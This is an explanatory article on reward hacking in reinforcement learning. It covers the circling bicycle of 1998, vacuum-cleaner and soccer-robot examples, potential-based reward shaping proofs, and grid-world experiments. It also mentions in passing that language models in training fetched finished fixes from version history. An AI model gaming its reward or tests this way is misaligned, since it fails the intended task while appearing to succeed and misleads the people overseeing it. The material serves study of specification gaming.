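# Reward loops and self-damage in reinforcement learning: the bicycle that rode in circles and related cases

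## What does it mean for a reward function to leave something unpenalised?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a fixed rule called the reward function gives it a number after each step, and training adjusts the program to increase the total. Engineers write the rule in advance, and sometimes behaviour they did not want gets the highest total. In 1998 a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles instead of going to its goal. A boat in a racing game circled, hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the course. Other programs have learned to end their own game early, or to wreck the body or vehicle under their control, because the rule gave no penalty for this, or a penalty smaller than the reward.

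### A vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt

In a footnote to their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) warned that a vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up could bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score. A later edition moved the point into the main text, in the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, where the machine cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor and cleans it up again. This is a thought experiment, and the book gives no figures for the dumping, so the figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

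In a simple example, a vacuum cleaner works in a room of ten squares, each with one unit of dirt on it. The vacuum cleaner is the agent, which the textbook defines as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators (here wheels, a motor and a brush). The state at each time step is which squares are dirty and how much dirt is in the machine's bag. The agent then takes an action, which can be to suck up one unit of dirt (driving to the next dirty square is part of the same step), empty its bag over the floor, or do nothing.

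A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Two examples are "if any square is dirty, suck; otherwise do nothing" and "if any square is dirty, suck; otherwise empty the bag". Training is a search among policies, guided by the reward function, which is the rule that gives the agent a number after each step. In this room, the reward function gives one point for each unit of dirt sucked up and zero for anything else.

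An episode is one run of the task, say a shift of 65 steps, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. The first policy collects ten units in ten steps and then stands still for 55 steps, for a return of 10. The second collects the same ten units in ten steps, then repeats a round of emptying the bag in one step and collecting everything again in ten. It completes five of these rounds in the remaining 55 steps, for a return of 10 + 5 × 10 = 60. Both policies leave the floor equally clean at the end of the shift.

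Most reinforcement learning counts later rewards for less. It multiplies each reward by a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that the return becomes

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.90. The policy that cleans once is then worth 9.6 and the dumping policy 44.3. The gap is smaller, but no positive discount factor closes it in this room. The policy that cleans once earns nothing more after the floor is clean, so any later point, however heavily discounted, makes dumping worth more.

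Ending the shift when the floor is clean does not help, because the machine can then collect more reward by never finishing. The clean floor becomes a terminal state, which ends the episode and any further reward or penalty. The best policy under this rule picks up nine units, empties the bag with one square still dirty, and starts again. In 65 steps it collects 59 points, while a machine that finishes the job collects 10.

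A single reward at the end, for a clean floor, would match what the owner wants more closely than a point per unit of dirt. But a machine that begins by acting more or less at random may seldom reach the end, and then training has little to work with. Designers therefore often add a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps that seem to lead towards the goal. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) warn in *Specification gaming* that shaping rewards can change which policy is best. The point per unit of dirt can be read as a shaping reward, since each unit in the bag is a step towards a clean floor, but the agent can empty the bag and be rewarded again for collecting the same dirt.

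### A price of zero

A reward function assigns a number to every combination of state, action and next state, including those the designer never considered. The rule for the vacuum cleaner doesn't mention emptying the bag, so emptying it earns zero, the same as standing still. The action therefore carries no penalty, even though people tend to read an omission as "undecided" or "obviously not allowed".

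Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) make the same point in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. They write that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference over the others. Even a small penalty per step, which designers sometimes add to make an agent hurry, can make breaking the vase the better policy. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that the robot loses 0.1 points per step and that going round the vase takes two extra steps. The robot then loses 0.2 points by avoiding the vase and nothing by breaking it. Adding a 0.1-point penalty for breaking the vase would not change the better policy; the penalty would have to exceed 0.2 points.

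Behaviour counts as unpenalised if the reward function deducts nothing for it, or deducts less than the behaviour earns. Suppose the owner of the vacuum cleaner deducts five points each time the machine empties its bag. Without discounting, five rounds of dumping and re-collecting the dirt still leave a return of 60 − 25 = 35, well above the 10 from cleaning once. A penalty of more than ten points per dump would end the practice, but the owner has to think of dumping first, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer can foresee and penalise every such disruption.

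*Intelligent Agents* proposes a different repair, which is to give one point for each clean square at each time step. A machine that cleans the floor once then earns 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 points while it works and ten points a step for the remaining 55 steps. The dumping policy earns 55 points for each of its six cleanings and nothing at the steps when the whole floor is dirty again.

| Policy over 65 steps | One point per unit collected | One point per clean square per step |
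|---|---|---|
| Clean once, then stand still | 10 | 605 |
| Clean, then dump and re-collect five times | 60 | 330 |

The new rule reverses the order, though it contains nothing about dumping. The chapter draws the general lesson that one should score what one wants in the environment rather than how one thinks the agent should behave.

A teaching program, *The Vacuum World*, avoids the problem in another way, possibly by accident. Its code awards 100 points for each piece of dirt inside the machine, although a comment describes the reward as being for each piece "vacuumed up", which would seem to reward dumping dirt and collecting it again. The code then subtracts one point per step, and 1,000 points if the machine has not returned home. Dumping dirt and collecting it again would therefore lose points, because it uses extra steps without increasing the amount of dirt inside the machine.

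Each repair covers only the thing it counts. The textbook suggests, in brackets, that one might add a penalty for electricity and noise, which implies that the clean-floor rule penalises neither. A machine also needs a sensor to tell whether a square is clean, so the reward can miss dirt that the sensor misses. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a simulated floor of 25 squares, four of them dirty and one of them a bin, and based the reward on how many squares a cheap sensor did not read as dirty. The agent could carry dirt to the bin or lay a rug over it. Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, and they earned almost the same reward. The policy that used rugs scored 24.0 out of 24 and disposed of no dirt, while the one that used the bin scored 23.9 and disposed of 3.6 units on average.

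Osei then trained an agent on the sensor score for 500 episodes. Its final policy laid two rugs and never took anything to the bin. The preprint gives its score as 23, although twenty clean squares and two rugs make 22, but the important result is the lack of deliveries. Osei deliberately created the gap and trained on a single layout, so the experiment shows that an agent can find such a gap unaided, but not how often agents do.

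### The reward and the intended task

The intended task is what the designers wanted done, and the reward function is their attempt to write it down. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish three specifications: the ideal specification, which would match the designer's wishes completely; the design specification, which the designer builds into the system; and the revealed specification, which is how the system behaves in use. For the vacuum cleaner, the ideal specification is a clean room, the design specification is a point per unit of dirt collected, and the revealed specification is repeatedly dumping dirt.

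The mismatch can also occur without computers. Rudner and Toner describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handler gave it fish for bringing in litter. The dolphin stored the litter in a corner of its pool and tore off small pieces, each of which it traded for a fish.

Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way that fails the intended task. Krakovna and colleagues call much the same thing specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The vacuum cleaner, the rugs and the dolphin are all examples. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports another, in which language models being trained to repair software fetched the finished fix from the project's version history.

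Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a test that doesn't require judging letter against spirit. They compare the true reward function with the proxy that stands in for it during training. The pair is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. The pair in the table above is hackable if the count of clean squares is taken as the true reward, because dumping wins 60 to 10 on units collected but loses 330 to 605 on clean squares.

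The same test shows that an omission need not do harm. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot with three rooms to clean, attic, bedroom and kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. Suppose the owner forgets the kitchen and rewards only the other two. Any change that raises the robot's score then cleans at least one more of the rewarded rooms, and the worst it can do elsewhere is to leave the kitchen dirty, so the owner never ends up worse off. Now suppose the owner rewards the attic alone. Cleaning the attic scores one and cleaning both other rooms scores zero, while the owner would have preferred the two rooms to the one. The first proxy is unhackable and the second is hackable. Roughly, leaving things out is safe as long as everything left out, taken together, matters less than any single thing left in. (At exact equality, as with the forgotten kitchen, the owner can fail to gain but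 cannot lose.)

A reward function is hackable in this sense if a bad change of policy exists, even if training never finds it. For example, a vacuum cleaner that never happens to empty its bag during training cannot discover that doing so earns reward. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, so the same slightly wrong reward function can look fine for years and fail when the training method improves.

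### Three ways an omission can pay

The cases in this field fall into three patterns, and the vacuum cleaner can be made to show each of them.

Dumping and re-collecting is a reward loop. The agent earns a positive total reward on a trip that returns it to a state it has already been in, so it can earn more by repeating the trip. The bicycle and the boat are also examples of this.

A reward function can also favour an early "death", meaning early arrival at a terminal state, because the penalties stop there. In a harder room, each unit of dirt takes three steps to reach and collect. The machine loses one point per step, and the episode ends when either the floor is clean or the machine falls down the stairs. Cleaning everything returns 10 − 30 = −20, while falling down stairs two steps away returns −2.

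Damage can also carry no penalty at all. Suppose the machine saves four steps by grinding across a metal door sill, which ruins its brush. The shortcut is worth four points, and the reward function has no term for the brush. If the brush fails only after the episode has ended, its failure cannot lower that episode's return. Such an agent may still do the job it was built for, in which case "reward hacking" is not quite the right name. Amodei and colleagues treat this kind of harm separately, as a negative side effect.

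Some of the deaths and much of the damage look like self-injury, a convenient label for harm to an agent's body, vehicle, game life or faculties. The label describes the event from outside and implies neither pain nor intention. The machine on the stairs has a policy with a return of −2 where the alternative was −20, which explains its behaviour without any reference to despair. The label also doesn't fit the circling bicycle, which was a case of a loop rather than self-injury.

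## What happened when an agent learned to ride a bicycle to a goal?

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set an agent the tasks of keeping a simulated bicycle upright and then riding it to a goal 1,000 metres from the start. They report in their abstract that they solved both problems. The experiment is famous for a failure along the way, when the agent received a bonus for getting closer to the goal and ended up riding in circles.

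### The bicycle and its controls

The bicycle was simulated on a computer using equations of motion. It covered 2.8 kilometres in 1,000 seconds, or about 10 kilometres an hour. That is slow for a bicycle, and bicycles become less stable as they slow down (Wertheim, 2007, *Bicycle stability in no-hands riding*). Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), notes that the front fork was vertical, a simplification that made the equations easier to derive but the agent's task harder.

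At each time step the agent received five numbers: the bicycle's lean from vertical, the speed and acceleration of that lean, the angle of the handlebars, and the speed at which they were turning. It then chose how much torque to apply to the handlebars and how far to shift the centre of mass to one side. In *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Randløv counts nine possible actions, presumably the combinations of three settings for each control.

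These five numbers are enough for balancing, but they don't include the bicycle's position or heading. With only these inputs, an agent could not tell whether it was riding towards the goal or away from it, so for the second problem it also needed to know where the goal was. Randløv and Alstrøm used two networks, one for balancing and one for steering towards the goal. The word "shaping" in their title covers training on a series of easier problems before the hard one, as well as adding an extra reward.

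### Learning from falls

In the balancing task, the agent received −1 when the bicycle fell and 0 at every other step. After a fall, the bicycle started again from the same spot. This reward doesn't identify which action caused the fall. In Randløv's example, the agent turns the handlebars a little one way, a little the other way and back again, and then the bicycle falls over. The −1 arrives after the last of these actions, although an earlier one may have caused the fall and the last may even have helped the bicycle balance.

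The learning rule, Sarsa(λ), deals with this by keeping a running estimate for every combination of state and action. The estimate, written Q(x, u), is the return the agent expects after taking action u in state x. After each step the rule computes an error,

δ = r + γQ(x′, u′) − Q(x, u)

where r is the reward that has just arrived and x′ and u′ are the next state and action. A positive δ means that things went better than expected. The rule then changes every estimate by α × δ × e, where α is a step size and e is the "eligibility trace", a number recording how recently the agent took that action in that state. Randløv, Barto and Rosenstein (2000), in *Combining Reinforcement Learning with a Local Control Algorithm*, set out the version in which the trace jumps to 1 when the agent takes the action and then shrinks by a factor of γλ at each step.

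For the bicycle, Randløv used α = 0.5, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so the trace shrinks by about 6% per step. Suppose all the estimates are still zero when the bicycle first falls. The error is −1, so the estimate for the last action drops by 0.5. An action taken ten steps earlier has a trace of 0.54, so its estimate drops by 0.27, while the estimate for an action taken fifty steps earlier drops by only 0.02. Over many falls, the estimates drop more for actions that cause falls than for actions that just happened to come shortly before them.

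The 40 agents each fell about 500 times, on average, while learning to ride. In one run that Randløv plotted, the longest of the first 151 rides was seven metres. Later the same agent could ride 30 or 40 metres at a time. Training stopped once an agent could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

An agent that never falls has a return of exactly zero, the highest possible in the balancing task, whether the bicycle goes straight, weaves or circles. The agent could therefore start the second problem with whatever path its balancing skill happened to produce.

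In her article Randløv states the premise behind the method. The designer arranges the reward so that an agent which maximises it will solve the task, and needs only to specify which states are good and which ones to avoid. She regards this as a great practical advantage, because the designer does not have to know the solution. A person who knows only the rules of chess could in principle train a chess player. (She also suggests picturing the agent as a small tin robot, rather like an old Nilfisk vacuum cleaner. The first item in her reference list is Russell and Norvig's textbook, whose footnote had already described a vacuum cleaner for which the premise fails.)

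### A bonus for getting closer

The premise held for balancing, but a goal a kilometre away is harder to reward. An untrained agent hardly ever reaches it, and at γ = 0.99 a reward 500 steps away is discounted to less than 0.7% of its full value. The agent therefore received a shaping reward, a bonus for progress towards the goal.

*Reward Shaping* (FF, 2021), a page of personal notes, gives the usual explanation for why the agent rode in circles. The agent received a positive reward whenever it made progress towards the goal and no penalty for riding away, so circling earned more than arriving. Personal notes written 23 years later are weak evidence about the experiment, but the arithmetic behind the explanation doesn't depend on the notes.

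Falling cost the agent a point, and riding away cost it nothing. With training, the falls became rare and the riding away continued.

### What a lap pays

In an idealised version of the bonus, the agent earns c points for every metre it moves closer to the goal and loses none for moving away. The direct ride brings it 1,000 metres closer, so it earns 1,000c points.

If the bicycle rides in a circle of radius r with the goal outside it, the nearest and farthest points of the circle differ by 2r in their distance from the goal. Riding from the farthest point to the nearest earns a reward of 2rc, and riding back out carries no penalty. Each lap is 2πr metres long, so circling earns 2rc ÷ 2πr = c/π, or about 0.32c, per metre ridden, whatever the radius.

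| Radius of circle | Length of lap | Bonus per lap | Laps needed to earn 1,000c | Distance ridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 63 m | 20c | 50 | 3.1 km |
| 30 m | 188 m | 60c | 16.7 | 3.1 km |
| 100 m | 628 m | 200c | 5 | 3.1 km |

A small circle gives little reward per lap, but the laps are short. On a circle of any size, the bicycle matches the reward from the direct ride after travelling π times the distance to the goal. Here that is about 3.1 kilometres, or 19 minutes at 2.8 metres per second. The direct ride takes six minutes, and if the episode ends at the goal, the agent can get no more reward.

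Circling collects more reward than riding directly to the goal only if the episode lasts long enough. If the goal task had stopped after 1,000 seconds, as the balancing task did, a circling bicycle would have collected about 891c, slightly less than the direct ride. If reaching the goal brought an extra 500c, circling would still catch up, but only after 4.7 kilometres. The exact form of the bonus matters less. With a flat reward for every step on which the bicycle points roughly towards the goal, a bicycle riding in a wide, distant circle would collect the reward half the time, and would overtake the direct ride after two kilometres instead of three.

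Even with unlimited time and no discounting, the bicycle would do better to ride straight for the goal, collect nearly 1,000c, and start looping just before it arrives than to circle near the start. The vacuum cleaner in the earlier example similarly left one square dirty so that its shift would not end. A long oval pointing at the goal is also a better loop than a circle. With 100-metre straights and turns of 10 metres' radius, it earns 120c on a lap of 263 metres, or 0.46c per metre. As the straights get longer, the rate approaches 0.5c per metre, half that of the direct ride, because the bicycle spends half its time heading almost straight for the goal.

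An agent that had learned to maximize the bonus would ride back and forth in long ovals near the goal. An agent that circles near the start also earns some bonus, but less than it could.

### What discounting does to the sum

The arithmetic so far counts a point earned after 19 minutes the same as a point earned now, but the agent's learning rule gave later points less weight. Randløv and Alstrøm give a discount factor of 0.99 per step for the balancing task. If they used the same factor for the goal task, the result of the comparison is very different.

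Call the bonus for one step of straight riding b. No path can earn more than b in a single step, because no path can close the distance faster than the bicycle moves. A long straight ride is therefore worth

b + 0.99b + 0.99²b + … = b ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100b

and circling, which averages b/π per step, is worth about 32b. (On a very large circle the figure depends on which part of the lap comes next, but it never exceeds that of the straight ride while the goal is still far off.) By this measure riding straight is about three times as good as circling.

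Circling can be better than riding directly to the goal only because the agent keeps collecting rewards after the direct ride would have ended. Discounting makes those later rewards worth less the farther away the goal is. If the goal is N steps away, the direct ride is worth 100b × (1 − 0.99ᴺ), which equals the 32b from circling forever when N ≈ 38. Circling forever is therefore better only when the goal is within about 38 steps.

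If a goal 1,000 metres away were 38 steps off, each step would cover 26 metres and the agent would make one decision every nine seconds, which is too slow to balance a bicycle. With a more plausible step of 10 centimetres (an invented figure), the goal would be 10,000 steps away, and circling would be the better policy only if the discount factor were above 0.99996.

The popular explanation is right that the bonus created a reward loop, in which the agent could keep adding to its total reward by riding in circles. But the agent probably wasn't maximising total reward. An agent that discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step should still prefer to ride straight, so something else must explain why this one didn't.

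### A stable habit

A slight bias to one side, if never corrected, is enough to make a bicycle go in a circle. Wertheim gives the radius of a bicycle's path as R = v²/(g sin A), where v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and A the angle of lean. At 2.8 metres per second, a steady lean of one degree gives a circle with a radius of about 46 metres, and two degrees gives 23 metres. To ride straight, the bicycle must have an average lean of zero, to within a fraction of a degree.

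The balancing task did not penalize such a bias, since every way of staying up had a return of zero. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, complains that an earlier reinforcement learner needed 1,700 practice rides and still could not ride in a straight line. He is very probably describing the Copenhagen agent, and if so, its difficulty riding straight was not entirely due to the bonus.

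The bonus still mattered because it rewarded circling. If the agent had lost c for each metre of retreat, a lap would have earned no net reward, and riding straight would have been better by the full c per metre. Because retreat carried no penalty, the advantage was only 0.68c per metre, which gave the agent a smaller incentive to change.

The progress bonus may also have reduced exploration. In the balancing task every estimate is zero or below, because the only nonzero reward is a penalty. If the estimates start at zero, as they did in Randløv and colleagues' experiments two years later, an untried action is always rated at least as high as the ones already tried, so the agent tries them all. With a one-sided progress bonus, the actions that keep the bicycle on its circle acquire positive estimates while untried actions stay at zero, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate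 stops exploring. Nothing on the outward half of the lap pushes the estimates back below zero. This is a conjecture about the 1998 agent, but it follows from the learning rule and doesn't require circling to be the best policy.

Leaving the circle also carries a risk of falling, which may have made circling reasonable for an agent of limited skill. Suppose that straightening up leads to an immediate fall with probability p, and otherwise to a long straight ride. Straightening up is then worth (1 − p) × 100b − p, compared with 32b for staying on the circle. If b is 0.0001 points per step, the agent should straighten up only if its chance of falling is below about 0.7%. If b is 0.01, it should accept a chance of up to 34%. These values of b are invented, but they show how strongly the acceptable risk depends on the size of the bonus relative to the penalty.

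It is hard to say how much each of these contributed. A simple test would be to rebuild the bicycle simulation, train agents with and without a penalty for moving away from the goal, and vary the discount factor. If agents circle just as often at a discount factor of 0.99 as at 0.99999, the long-run reward from circling cannot be the main cause.

### The retellings disagree

Many people have retold the story, and its details vary. In some versions the bicycle makes tiny circles near the start, and in others it circles the goal.

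Circling near the start is consistent with a habit, since an agent that leaned slightly would curve as soon as it set off. The circles may have been "tiny" only relative to the distance to the goal. At this speed, a circle with a radius of three metres would require a lean of 15 degrees, which is a lot for a beginner. A circle with a radius of 30 metres would need only a degree and a half, and it would still look tiny on a map with the goal a kilometre away.

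A bicycle circling the goal would earn no bonus if the circle were centred on the goal, because its distance from the goal would never change. If the goal were inside the circle but off-centre, each lap would earn 2c times the distance between the goal and the centre, where c is the bonus per unit of progress. This is less than 2rc, where r is the circle's radius. The bicycle would earn the full 2rc per lap by looping beside the goal, with the goal outside the circle. A perfect maximiser that didn't discount future rewards would do roughly this, so a retelling that puts the loops there describes a clever exploit rather than a habit.

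Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a third version. The task is again to balance a bicycle and ride it to a distant goal, but the extra reward is for balancing. The accumulated balancing rewards may exceed the reward for reaching the goal, and the agent may learn to go in circles if turning towards the goal involves a risk. A reward function can fail this way because reaching the goal ends the balancing rewards. A penalty for riding away from the goal would not fix this unless it outweighed the reward for staying upright. The slides don't name the 1998 experiment and would describe it poorly, because Randløv's reward for an upright step in the balancing task was zero.

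Other papers cite the experiment without mentioning the circles. *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) cites it as a demonstration that a shaping reward can teach an agent to ride towards a goal. This is fair, since Randløv and Alstrøm report that the agent eventually succeeded, and the experiment shows the usefulness of shaping as well as its risks.

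### After the circles

The direct fix is to subtract as much reward for each metre the agent moves away from the goal as the bonus adds for each metre it moves closer. The total bonus for a lap of the circle is then 2rc − 2rc = 0, while the bonus for riding to the goal is still 1,000c. Laud and DeJong note that in 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved in general which shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

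By 2000, Randløv was penalizing retreat in a different task. She, Barto and Rosenstein trained an agent to swing a double pendulum up into a region near the vertical, where a conventional controller took over. The agent gained 1 point for entering the region and lost 2 if the pendulum fell out again, so each round trip lost a point, on top of a penalty of 1 for each step spent outside. They said they penalized falling out because a reward for entry alone would also reward the agent for reaching states from which the controller could not hold the pendulum. The agent at first entered such states more and more often, then learned to avoid them.

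About twenty years after the original experiment, researchers used newer learning algorithms to train a single agent to ride to a target without a shaping bonus, with much the same model of the bicycle. The bonus had compensated for the limits of the original learning method, and a better method made it unnecessary for this task.

Recent work has also mostly dropped the distant goal. Designers now tend to reward a bicycle for several things together, such as staying upright, holding a set speed and following a steering command. From the beginning, these rewards usually fall when the bicycle strays to either side of the command. Designers also vary the simulator's physics at random during training so that the policy will work on a real machine. The Robotics and AI Institute's Ultra Mobility Vehicle, described in Circuit Digest's *Advancing Robot Bikes with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), balances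 without a gyroscope by steering its front wheel and moving a weighted top section up and down, and can jump onto high surfaces. Other controllers follow a path that the designers set ahead of the bicycle, and have been tested on courses including slaloms, lane changes and full circles.

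## Why can riding in circles pay, and which bonuses prevent it?

Riding in circles can earn reward because the one-sided bonus does not subtract the metres lost on each lap. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a short formula for the bonuses that avoid this fault in every environment.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on their paper, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the fourth. Every move along the row costs one point, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100, so the direct ride from the first position is worth 97 points. If the designer adds three points for each forward move along the row, those moves earn 2 points, while backward moves still cost 1. Each round trip forward and back therefore earns one point. The direct ride is now worth 106 points, but 107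 round trips earn 107, and without a time limit the agent can always earn more by making another round trip before reaching the goal.

Klassen's repair gives the four positions the values 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds the change in value to the reward for each move. Forward moves still earn 2 points, but backward moves now lose 4, so a round trip loses 2, as it did before the designer added any bonus. The direct ride still earns 106.

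The lecture also quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's own account, in which the bicycle rode in circles with radii of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Retellings that put the circles around the goal are therefore wrong. Wide circles near the start are better explained by a habit left over from balancing than by a well-optimised exploit.

### A sum that collapses

The value attached to each state is its potential, written Φ(s). A potential-based bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

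F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount factor. In Klassen's example γ is 1, so the bonus is simply the change in potential.

A three-step route through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃ earns three bonuses. Discounting multiplies the second by γ and the third by γ².

| Step | Bonus after discounting |
|---|---|
| 1 | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| 2 | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
| 3 | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |

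The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). They cancel, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

and the states in between have dropped out of it.

A closed loop of L steps ends in the state where it began, so the total bonus is (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀). Without discounting, the total is zero. With γ = 0.99 and a six-step loop, the total is about −0.06 times the potential of the starting state, which is a small gain if that potential is negative.

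The agent cannot profit from that gain. If it repeats the loop for ever, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), the same total as for every other endless route from the same state, because the last term of the sum is multiplied by γᵀ, which shrinks towards zero. This requires the potential to be bounded, a condition that *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) includes in its statement of the theorem.

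### Why the best policy stays the same

The theorem covers the choice of every action, including actions with random results. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest average return that the agent can get after taking action a in state s. It equals the reward for that step plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards, averaged over the states s′ to which the action may lead:

Q*(s, a) = average of [ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

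The proof in Klassen's lecture subtracts Φ(s) from both sides, then adds γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and takes it away again. The equation becomes

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The reward is now r + F, the original reward plus the bonus. The quantity Q* − Φ stands where Q* stood before on both sides of the equation, so it must be the highest return in the task with the bonus. The same Φ(s) is subtracted from the value of every action in state s, so the order of the actions does not change, and the best actions are the same with and without the bonus. The same identity holds for any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

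The proof does not require the potential to be sensible. A designer could make Φ rise with distance from the goal, and the best policy would still lead to the goal, though the agent might take longer to learn it. The ideal potential is the best achievable return from each state. With this potential, the best action in every state has a value of zero and all others have negative values, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. But as Adamczyk and colleagues point out, a designer who knew those returns would already have solved the task.

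In practice, designers estimate the potential. Ng and colleagues tried this on a square grid where the agent lost a point with each step and moved in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. An agent ten squares from its goal would need roughly 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 steps, so they gave its square a potential of −12.5. They also tried half that value. According to Adamczyk and colleagues, such shaping made training in grid worlds much more efficient.

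### The soccer robot

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, repeat a story from a paper by Ng and colleagues, in which a soccer-playing robot was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Parr's Brown University lecture *Shaping* (2024), which also describes a bicycle that collects a bonus for balancing, adds that the robot never tries to score. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the behaviour only as something such an agent might learn. None of the three gives figures, so the story is better evidence of how a reward loop works than of how often one occurs.

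The vibration suggests that the robot received the bonus for each new contact with the ball. If it had received points for every moment of contact, it could have just leaned on the ball.

Suppose (with invented figures) that each new touch earns one point and takes two steps, one away from the ball and one back. Scoring a goal earns 100 points and takes 100 steps. At γ = 0.99 the goal is worth 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 points, while touching the ball every second step for ever is worth about 50. Vibrating therefore earns more than scoring, even though the bonus for a touch is a hundredth of the reward for a goal. Discounting does not prevent this, because the soccer robot can collect the next bonus almost at once while staying near the ball. It did protect the bicycle, whose goal was far away and which earned the most bonus by riding straight towards it.

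A potential-based bonus removes the gain from touching the ball repeatedly. If contact with the ball has a potential of 1 and everything else has a potential of 0, touching the ball gives a reward of γ × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Leaving it on the next step gives −1, which is discounted to −0.99, so the two cancel. The robot still gets an immediate reward for reaching the ball, but leaving and touching it again adds nothing to its total.

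### What can go wrong with any other bonus

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any added bonus that does not have the potential-based form may change the best policy for the worse, unless the designer knows more about the environment. (Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is harmless, but adds no guidance.)

The argument is simplest without discounting. Parr starts by requiring that the bonus add up to zero around every loop. If the agent can get from any state to any other, all routes between two states must then earn the same total bonus. Otherwise, two routes with different totals could be completed by the same return route, and the resulting loops couldn't both add up to zero. The designer can therefore pick a starting state and define Φ(s) as the total bonus collected on the way from there to s. The bonus for a step from s to s′ is then a difference of potentials,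 Φ(s′) − Φ(s), even if the designer didn't plan it that way.

Suppose the bonus adds up to +2 around some loop. If the task itself gives −1 for each lap and 0 for standing still, the agent should stand still, but with the bonus it gains one point per lap by going around. If the bonus adds up to −2 instead, a patrol robot that should gain one point per lap loses one, so it does better by staying at home. A designer who does not know the task's own rewards cannot rule out either case.

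With that knowledge, other bonuses can be safe. If each move in Klassen's row carried a penalty of two points instead of one, a round trip would lose one point even with the three-point bonus for moving forward, and the direct ride would remain the best policy. The converse therefore doesn't rule out every bonus outside the formula, but the safety of each one depends on facts about the environment that somebody has to check.

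### The one-sided bonus on trial

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared the two kinds of bonus on two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for training agents. In both tasks, the agent starts in one corner of a nine-by-nine grid and has 324 steps to reach the opposite corner. A line with a single opening crosses the grid, and the opening is in a different place each time. The line is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into the lava ends the episode.

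The agent earned up to one point for reaching the goal, less if it arrived more slowly, and nothing for anything else. It had no memory and saw only a seven-by-seven or five-by-five block of cells around it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained it with PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, and changed only the bonus between conditions. Each condition had ten runs of three million steps. The researchers fixed their main comparisons and statistical tests in advance, and they tested the trained agents on the task reward alone.

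For the straight-line potential they divided the distance to the goal by its value at the start and put a minus sign in front, so the potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. The potential-based bonus was γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with γ = 0.99. The one-sided bonus used the same distances but kept only the gains:

max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s))

The smallest loop runs back and forth between two neighbouring cells. It takes six actions, because the agent has to turn twice before each move. Under the one-sided bonus, one cell of progress is worth at most 0.118, and repeating the loop forever is worth up to 0.118 ÷ (1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0. Under the potential-based bonus, one round trip is worth at most about 0.06 and repeating it forever is worth up to about 1, but any other route from the same cell earns just as much from the bonus.

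The 2.0 is enough to make looping worth more than going to the goal. On an open grid of this size, ignoring the wall, walking straight to the goal is worth about 1.8 with the one-sided bonus included. Walking to within two cells of it and then stepping back and forth until time runs out is worth about 2.4. The goal is only a dozen moves away, which is too near for discounting to make looping the worse choice.

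None of the 20 runs with the one-sided bonus learned either task. These are the results with the larger view:

| Bonus | Final success, SimpleCrossing | Final success, LavaCrossing | Early LavaCrossing episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 22.5% |
| Straight-line distance, one-sided | 0% | 0% | 7.7% |
| Straight-line distance, potential-based | 97% | 61% | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path distance, potential-based | 98% | 93% | 28.9% |

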